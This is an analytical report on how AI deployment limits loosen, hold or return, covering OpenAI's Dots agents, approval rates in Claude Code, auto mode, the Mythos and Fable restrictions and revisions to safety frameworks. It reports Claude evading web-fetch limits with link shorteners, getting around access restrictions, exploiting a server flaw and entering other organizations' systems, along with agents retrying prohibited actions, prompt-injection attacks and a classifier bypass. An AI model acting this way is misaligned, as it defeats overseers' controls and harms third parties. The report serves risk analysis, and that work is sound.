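OpenAI's Dots are the most recent case and one of the best documented. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) covered their launch on September 29, 2026. Each dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser. It can follow up on tasks over email, text message and Slack without a new request from its user.

The appendix on Dots in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the company tested before launch. In one test, OpenAI ran a simulated inbox 100 times, with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks each time. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, an attacking model kept refining a single email, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

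These are strong results, but an always-on agent processes a lot of email. If the 16,600 attacks were independent, the rule of three used earlier for GPT-2 would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.018%. At that rate, a million dots each receiving one such attack a month would see about 180 successful attacks a month. The real uncertainty is larger because the attacks came from one attacking model and shared 100 simulated inboxes.

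OpenAI also measured how well the underlying model obeys restrictions. The model never completed an action after an automatic reviewer blocked it, but it kept trying in 15% to 17% of runs when a warning prohibited the action. The two tests differ in design, but the gap is a reason to give less credit to a limit that exists only as an instruction to the agent.

OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, reported on November 20 that OpenAI was testing them on the $20 plan. On December 2, 64 days after the first release, OpenAI opened them to all $20 subscribers and to users in Europe. Between those two releases, it let Dots pay for purchases, at first only for adult US subscribers on the $100 plan. The user has to review each order and approve it with a face or fingerprint scan. This check is stricter than clicking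 on a prompt, but it was introduced along with an ability to make payments that OpenAI's agents had not had in this form.

The December widening had a condition attached, though it was about cost. In November, OpenAI's Adam Fry had said that reaching a mass audience would need a breakthrough in computing efficiency. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers that condition met and also credits early users with helping to make Dots more reliable. Fry's remark came about five weeks after the launch, too late for a forecast made in September. Even then it was only a vague sign of what was coming, because he gave no date or target cost.

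The efficiency gain came partly from changing the models. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch, but since November OpenAI has routed tasks among several models. The September tests are therefore weaker evidence about the product $20 subscribers received, even though it has the same name and kinds of permission.

### From limits to checks

| Original limit | Set | Loosened | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
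| OpenAI's browser could only fetch pages | March 2023 | January 2025, with Operator | Confirmation before important steps |
| No internet for OpenAI's code-running tools | March 2023 | June 2025, in Codex | Access off by default; users choose sites |
| OpenAI's browser agent for $200 subscribers | January 2025 | July 2025 | Confirmations kept |
| Claude for Chrome limited to 1,000 testers, with approvals | August 2025 | 2026 | Classifier checks each action |
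| Dots for $100 subscribers | September 2026 | December 2026 | Confirmation policy kept |

In 2023, OpenAI withheld abilities as a safeguard. By 2025, agents had those abilities but were supposed to ask a person for permission before using them, and in 2026 developers began letting another model answer these requests. In October 2026, OpenAI added an API option for a model to approve or deny agents' permission requests, a week after it let agents schedule their own follow-up work.

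A risk model credits access limits and approval steps in different places. A browser that cannot submit forms spends zero hours able to submit a harmful one, so the limit lowers exposure. An approval step doesn't change exposure, but it lowers the event rate by the share of harmful actions it stops, which is its catch rate. Modeling a switch from an access limit to an approval step therefore requires a measured catch rate, and until recently almost nobody had one for human approval.

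### How often people approve without looking

The best public data on approvals concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used it between late 2025 and early 2026.

Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic had not changed the default in that time.

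Experience may not explain the whole increase. A user has to run about five sessions a day to reach 750 within five months, and people who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. The cause matters less for an exposure estimate, because heavy users contribute most of the sessions either way.

The same users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and for most coding errors, watching may work as well as approving each action. But users can interrupt only after the agent has started, which offers little protection against a deletion that takes a second.

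The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The median did not reflect this growth. By August, Anthropic was describing runs of several hours as practical with its newer models, but it published no updated distribution of turn lengths.

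Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single actions such as running a command, from customers' agents on its API. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the involvement figures are upper limits.

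Later figures show users giving agents more access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and that 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

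When Claude did ask for permission, users approved 97% of requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A user who read every request closely would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe, so neither figure proves that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to read.

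### What an approval prompt stops

Anthropic measured attention directly by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

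Anthropic then tested auto mode, the classifier it planned to use in place of approval requests, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers with their own files at risk would probably be more careful. Even so, a 13.6% catch rate is far below what an analyst would assume after reading that a person must approve every action. If a quarter of sessions skip approval and people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, approval stops about 10% overall. This is a rough estimate because it combines a lab result with usage data and assumes that dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions. Because of the decline over a session, a restriction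 can also lose most of its effect in an afternoon without anyone loosening it.

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a preview that users had to turn on. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) recommended using the mode in isolated environments. The mode became generally available on July 10 and the default for most individual and team plans on August 14, less than five months after the preview. By then Anthropic had narrowed its recommendation to having users review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

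Making auto mode the default counts as erosion here because Anthropic had not said in March what result would justify it. But the change had far more evidence behind it than any step of OpenAI's GPT-2 release, and it tightened restrictions for people who had been skipping permissions. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest approval rules, which would otherwise let commands bypass the classifier.

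The August comparison was with an average user. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action. In its earlier tests on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping what its user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. The evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the systems flagged one group more readily than the other.

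Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its newest models against prompt injection, and none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode. The attacks were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so they are less informative than 720 separate attacks. Auto mode may also have contributed little to this result, because the success rate against the same models was only 0.09% with permission checks off and no classifier. The test did not cover Anthropic's Chrome extension, so its result can't be compared with the 11.2% from 2025.

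Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package before running tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack, because each step resembles ordinary work.

A better check can also lead to more use. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In the study, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let more through than people did. A 25% increase is far smaller than that, but agents running in parallel all night could come closer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents such sessions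 as a reason to adopt auto mode.

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps for individuals and teams. The figures it published in August apply only to Claude Code. Programmers can often undo a bad change because they keep earlier versions of their files, but a sent email can't be undone this way.

### More use under the same rules

At its October 2025 developer conference, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and 6 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a minute on its API. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the 2023 figures as 100 million users and about 300 million tokens a minute. In two years, the number of users had grown about eightfold and API use about twentyfold.

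By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. Alphabet said the following month that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These figures don't separate out agent use, and most chatbot users never ask a chatbot to act on their accounts.

Falling prices let a user do more under an unchanged spending limit. In July 2026, OpenAI let API customers set a hard monthly cap on spending. GPT-5.6 Sol then cost about $30 per million output tokens. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $10 per million. A customer who set a $1,000 cap in July and spent it all on output could buy about 33 million tokens a month then and 100 million two months later.

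The cost of a finished task can fall faster still. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's harder tests of everyday errands, such as ordering groceries, according to the company. OpenAI also raises some usage limits automatically, by moving API customers to a higher tier once their total purchases reach a set amount. That rule is public, so an analyst can treat the increase as planned widening, but only by forecasting how much customers will spend.

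Users' growing experience adds to these effects. Suppose beginners run a coding agent without manual approval in 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in 40%. All users start as beginners, then the number of users doubles while the original users become experienced. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the share without manual approval rises to 30% while total sessions double. The number of sessions without manual approval therefore triples, although the developer hasn't lifted any restriction.

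### Choosing what to count

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people could cause or suffer harm | How much each person uses the system, and for what |
| Tokens | Total volume of model activity | Whether the model is acting or only reading and writing |
| Agent-hours | Time during which an agent could act | Speed, waiting time, and agents running in parallel |
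| Permissions | What an agent could do | Whether it ever does it |

User counts are the easiest figures to find and the least informative about agents. A person who runs Claude Code for 40 hours a month and a person whose dot agent is always on each count as one user, although the second agent is available for about 720 hours a month. The problem is worse for counts of API customers, because one customer may run a service for thousands of people.

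Token counts track intensity of use better, but changes in model efficiency distort them. Altman described GPT-5.6 Sol as 54% more token-efficient on coding jobs. If that means 54% fewer tokens per job, a company's token count could fall by more than half while its agents took the same actions. Token counts also don't measure how much damage an action can do, since a command that deletes a database may use fewer tokens than an email.

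Agent-hours, the unit used in the first section's examples, fit risks that build up while an agent is working, but an hour may include many more actions as models speed up. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than its standard one. An always-on agent may instead take few actions per hour because it spends most of its time waiting for replies. An analyst can handle parallel agents by counting each one's hours separately, but developers often can't do this for their customers. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same agent session.

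Counting permissions captures changes that the other three units miss, such as Codex users turning on internet access, but it can also overstate exposure. Willison (2023) noted Altman's remark that ChatGPT plugins had not found a market, and said that he himself used the browser and code interpreter daily but hardly any outside plugins. Counting every available plugin would have exaggerated how much the model was acting through them. Counting permissions per user is also awkward, because a person can give different permissions to two accounts in the same app, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

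The unit closest to a specific harm is often the action that could cause it. An analyst worried about deleted data would count deletion commands, and one worried about fraud would count payments. Anthropic's sample of tool calls is close to this kind of count, and its 0.8% irreversible share would amount to about 8,000 actions. The sample gives extra weight to coding agents, which make many small edits, so the share could be higher among agents that take fewer but more consequential actions.

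Developers rarely publish counts of agent-hours or risky actions, so an outside analyst will usually have to estimate them from the number of users or tokens. Each conversion rate needs its own date, because a ratio measured before August 2026, when most Claude Code sessions still started under manual approval, would no longer describe the product in September.

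## Restrictions that held, were reimposed or could not be restored

Most of the restrictions described so far loosened within a year. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service was an exception, and 2026 brought several bigger ones. A US government order took a new model offline for everyone three days after its launch, and Anthropic has limited its models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted users since April. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't later withdraw the model or restrict access to it, because nobody can take the copies back.

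### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to a small group of organizations that defend important software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their flaws before attackers had a similar model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the first group had about 50 partners. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

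Anthropic also said it hoped to offer abilities at this level to all its users once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". This condition was closer to a test than anything OpenAI had said about GPT-2, but Anthropic did not define "strong enough", and it alone would judge whether its safeguards qualified.

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

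In June, the April restriction still limited use of the model for hacking to vetted organizations, except for whatever got past Fable's classifiers. But it had mostly stopped limiting the risk that the model itself misbehaves while working as an agent, because the general public was now using the same underlying model. Classifiers that look for dangerous user requests do little to stop an agent from deleting files nobody asked it to delete. An analyst would need separate exposure figures for the two risks.

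### The order of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order therefore reduced exposure far more than its wording implied. It did not cover Anthropic's other models.

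The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

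Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). If Anthropic and Stamos are right, blocking this technique prevented little harm, since an attacker could have used another model.

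The main argument for the order is speed. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. On June 12 nobody could be sure that the bypass Amazon had found was the worst one, and a pause gave the government time to check. This argument supports a short pause better than a long one.

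White House adviser David Sacks wrote publicly that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would then return to general release. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) says a source told Reuters there were more than 100. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

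| Date in 2026 | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| April | Not yet released | Mythos Preview: about 50 partners |
| Early June | Not yet released | About 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | Fable 5: all users | Mythos 5: Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Nobody | Mythos 5: nobody |
| June 26 | Nobody | Mythos 5: more than 100 US organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5: all users | Mythos 5: approved US organizations |
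| September 1 | Fable 5.1: all users | Mythos 5.1: a set of US organizations |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2: all users | Mythos 5.2: vetted organizations, by application |

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, which removes about 5% of the exposure in an estimate covering the model's first year, assuming steady use. A usage cap that cut use by 10% all year would deserve about twice the credit, even though it would have received little news coverage.

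### What changed after the models returned

The new classifier could have mattered more than the shutdown, because it stayed in place after Fable 5 came back. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With that release, it loosened the cybersecurity safeguards so that users of its coding agent would see about 60% fewer interventions per session.

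The drop came partly because Anthropic now let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, so Anthropic was allowing much of the behavior it had trained a classifier to block two months earlier. The change counts as erosion because in June the company had promised to reduce false alarms but gave no date or test. But if weaker models could already find the same flaws, the block had been hindering defenders more than attackers.

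Anthropic loosened a second June limit at the same time. This limit required it to keep all data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. On September 1, after 84 days, Anthropic let eligible business customers use Fable with no data retention. It planned to replace the rule with automated monitoring of data that customers store themselves, but the monitoring was due to arrive in phases from the fall, so those customers had neither safeguard in the meantime.

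Access to Mythos stayed much tighter. At the June launch, Anthropic told Axios it had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. Foreign Glasswing partners could use the model for three days that month. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that after the order ended, only US organizations approved by the federal government could use it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organizations, while Anthropic worked with the government on adding foreign ones. The limit on foreign access outlasted the order that created it by at least two months.

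Anthropic widened access indirectly instead. From August 21, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for vulnerabilities through a product called Claude Security. They receive findings and suggested patches but can't prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior requires direct access. In the exposure formula, the number of users rises while the share of use that could cause harm falls. The net effect is uncertain because Anthropic published no figures for either. A list of flaws is also useful to an attacker if the customer scans code that other people run, which includes most open-source code.

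By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos through two verification programs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programs as recently expanded, but only vetted organizations can get access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The vetting requirement has lasted about eight months, through four versions of the model. As with OpenAI's GPT-3 waitlist, exposure can grow while the restriction stays in force, especially now that the price per token is less than half what it was for Mythos Preview.

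### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised a general release "in the coming weeks" and said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

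The Commerce Department approved the general release after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI began the rollout on July 9 (Quartz, 2026), 13 days after the preview started. It had planned to widen access on a rough schedule, and it kept to that schedule. An analyst who read the June announcement could correctly have given the limit almost no credit in an annual estimate, because 13 days is under 4% of a year.

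Longer holds are possible. An executive order from early June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. A full 30-day hold would cover about 8% of a model's first year. It could reduce risk by more than 8% if the tests find a flaw that the developer then fixes, but a risk model should count that reduction in the event rate.

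Nobody outside the talks could tell what would satisfy the government in either case. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who gets access, without a law or a process. Her objection is about fairness, but the lack of published criteria also prevents analysts from predicting which models the government will hold back or how long it will take to approve them.

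### New limits after incidents

Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat conversations was an early example of a developer tightening access after something went wrong, but Microsoft began raising it after four days. A restriction on Google's Gemini chatbot lasted much longer. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it drew historical figures, including German soldiers of the Nazi era, with implausible ethnicities. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the feature should return within a couple of weeks, but Google didn't begin restoring it until late August, about six months after disabling it, and at first only for paying subscribers.

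In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes earlier cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

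This limit covers only Anthropic's own tests, so it does not reduce customers' exposure, since their agents can still browse. It could also make that exposure harder to estimate if tests without live websites reveal less about how the model behaves on them.

In another group of cases, Claude itself caused the lapse by using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Counting announcements of loosened limits would miss such lapses, which may become more likely as models get better at finding workarounds.

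A restriction can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set containing it.

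Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though the search relied on a model to recognize them. Even so, for about seven months Anthropic's records would have wrongly shown that the limit on internet access was in force for some of these tests, and an estimate of persistence based on those records would have been too high.

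### Limits that have lasted for years

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave access to a small group of partners and said it would decide later whether and how to release the technology widely. A year later, it still had not released it widely. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had partly loosened the restriction, offering custom voices through its API only to eligible customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent.

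Microsoft has followed a similar policy for longer. When it made its custom voice service generally available in 2021, it required customers to apply and describe their intended use, and it still did in 2025.

These limits are better evidence of how OpenAI and Microsoft behaved than of how much voice cloning took place overall. The startup ElevenLabs opened a cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Within days people were using it to make celebrities appear to say abusive things, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. Its cheapest plan with cloning cost about $5 a month, so someone OpenAI turned away could easily use ElevenLabs instead. A risk model should give OpenAI's restriction full credit, for as long as it lasts, when estimating the harm from Voice Engine, but much less when estimating the harm from voice cloning in general.

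In June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police using its face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare faces in criminal investigations. It extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021, and the ban was still in its service terms in 2024. The case shows that a developer can extend a restriction that was due to expire, though Rekognition is a much narrower system than a chatbot.

### Why published weights are different

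Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours because every request passed through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer can't shut off weights that people have already downloaded. Deleting the download page doesn't help, because anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere.

Meta could not restore its limits on access to the language model Llama after the weights leaked. In February 2023, it began offering the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to some of the sites hosting copies, but the weights continued to circulate. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for most commercial uses.

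In 2022, Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened hosted access to the model. The leak mostly brought forward a release the company had already planned. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI voluntarily published the weights of its model Kimi K3, 11 days after opening hosted access.

Hosting a model for only 11 or 12 days before publishing its weights leaves little time to learn from use. If Moonshot had seen no serious misuse of Kimi K3 in that time, the 95% upper bound at the same level of use would still have been about 100 cases a year (by the rule of three, 3 ÷ 11 × 365), even with perfect monitoring. A developer that discovers a problem in the third month can act on it if it has kept the weights, but if it has published them, it can only warn people, or release a safer version and hope that they switch.

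Publishing the weights also weakens any later restriction on the hosted service. If 40% of a model's use takes place on independent copies, shutting down the developer's service would remove at most 60% of the exposure, and less if its customers moved to the copies. If Fable 5's weights had been public from June 9, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the model after the order three days later.

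The damage is limited because far fewer people have the expensive hardware needed to run a large model than can download a copy, although hosting companies can rent access to the rest. Use of an old copy also usually declines as people move to better models. Neither limit helps much against an attacker who has the hardware and wants a model with no safeguards.

A developer can permanently lose some control even over a hosted model. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train another model, which can then circulate without the original's safeguards. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one common distillation technique for new API accounts and said it would extend the block to all users with future models. The block came on the same day that other restrictions were loosened, and it can't recover anything that distillers had already extracted.

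### Whether it matters who set the restriction

| Restriction | Set by | What the setter said about its end | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 weights withheld after hosted access opened | Moonshot AI | – | 11 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited to approved customers | OpenAI, at the US government's request | "In the coming weeks" | 13 days |
| Foreign nationals barred from Fable 5 | US government | Adviser hoped to lift it after a fix | 18 days |
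| Mythos-level model withheld from general users | Anthropic | When safeguards are strong enough | About 2 months |
| No Gemini images of people | Google | A couple of weeks | 6 months |
| Mythos limited to vetted organizations | Anthropic, later with government approval | Gradual expansion, no date | 8 months, still in force |
| Voice Engine limited to selected customers | OpenAI | Would decide later | At least 21 months |
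| Police barred from Rekognition face comparison | Amazon | One year, later indefinite | At least 4 years |

The two restrictions that the government imposed on its own or requested ended in under three weeks, while those that developers set themselves lasted from 11 days to several years. This is too little evidence to conclude that government restrictions are short-lived, because the two cases date from the same month, June 2026, involved the same department and responded to the same worry about hacking. The government also continued to influence who could use Mythos after its formal order ended.

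The scope of a restriction seems to be a better guide to how long it will last than who set it. Limits that kept a new flagship model from the general public ended within about two months. The limits that lasted longest covered a narrower ability, such as imitating a voice or finding exploits, while the developer kept selling its other products. Announced end dates were a less useful guide. OpenAI kept to its rough schedule for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Google's planned two-week restriction lasted six months, and Amazon's one-year restriction lasted at least four years.

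This table overrepresents limits that lasted or came back, the opposite bias from the earlier table of mostly OpenAI restrictions, so combining the two would not give a usable lapse rate. The cases do show that a forecast should include the chance of reimposition as well as lapse, at least while the developer controls every copy. Once the weights are public, the chance of restoring a limit on who can use that model is close to zero.

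## Comparisons of successive policy documents

Researchers can count changes more systematically in policy documents than in release records, which mostly preserve the restrictions that made news. They can list every promise in one version of a policy and look for each in the next. Most leading developers now publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will test for and respond to catastrophic risks from their models. Frameworks cover when the developer will hold a model back and which safeguards must be in place before release. They seldom limit a particular product, but revising them can affect how long later restrictions last.

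### How Zhu traced the commitments

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute made the first systematic comparison in *Silent Revision* (2026). Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Only seven developers had issued more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven.

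Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, in terms as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu compared each commitment with its counterpart, if any, in the next version and coded the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Relocated commitments remained only in a companion document or a list of nonbinding recommendations. Zhu coded commitments with no predecessor as added. The twelve pairs of versions yielded 710 coded commitments.

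Zhu counted a commitment as changed only if the new text altered its scope, its threshold or trigger, who was responsible, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Microsoft, for example, first promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and later at least every twelve months, which Zhu coded as a weakening.

Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. This rule tilts the results slightly toward weakening. Leaving out the 54 mixed cases lowers the main figure from 75% to 70%.

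### What happened to the commitments

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 of which (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers also added 173 commitments. No single developer accounts for the pattern, since excluding any one of them leaves the 75% share between 67% and 78%.

| Revision | Months between versions | Commitments in earlier version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Added |
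|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 13 | 73 | 47 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 9 | 69 | 56 | 26 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 16 | 41 | 30 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 | 33 | 17 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 7 | 39 | 6 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 14 | 49 | 11 | 57 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 12 | 40 | 9 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 25 | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| xAI draft, February 10 to 20, 2025 | Under 1 | 42 | 1 | 0 |
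| xAI February to August 2025 | 6 | 42 | 17 | 7 |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 4 | 43 | 1 | 5 |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 | 48 | 24 | 10 |

Three revisions each loosened fewer than half of the existing commitments they changed. Google DeepMind's 2026 update loosened six and strengthened ten. Meta's loosened 11, strengthened 13 and added 57 new ones. xAI's December 2025 update changed only four existing commitments and loosened one of them.

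Meta's revision also shows a weakness of counting changes. The older framework barred the release of a model that reached the "high" risk threshold, while the new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. For an exposure estimate, this change could matter more than the 13 strengthened commitments combined, but it counts as one weakening. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the older framework already called for Meta to work on reducing such a model's risk to moderate.

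The 75% figure is a share of changes, so it excludes commitments that stayed the same. An analyst interested in persistence needs the share of all existing commitments that were loosened or dropped. The earlier versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments, and the next versions loosened or dropped 43% of them. The share ranged from 2% in two of xAI's revisions to 81% in Anthropic's version 3.0.

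Even 43% is probably too high for a typical revision. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and Zhu left most of the smaller revisions out of the main count. Zhu traced one of these smaller revisions separately and found that only four of about 60 commitments had weakened. The figure also excludes the five developers with a single version, four of which (Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA) had kept the same framework since February 2025.

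### Whether readers could see the changes

Zhu then checked whether developers disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions, such as changelogs or announcements. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, including additions. Developers clearly identified 36% of these changes, mentioned 34% only in general terms, and did not mention the remaining 30%.

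The changelog entry for Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions counts as a vague mention. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader would know that the schedule had changed but not that the discussions had become less frequent.

If vague mentions count as failures, developers did not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If only complete omissions count, the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not conclude that developers meant to hide weakenings, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

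The statistical evidence for this gap is modest. Zhu's test gives a p-value of 0.022 but treats every change as independent, even though one team may have written all the entries for a revision. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally visible, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Some comparisons also rest on very few cases, such as OpenAI's two strengthenings.

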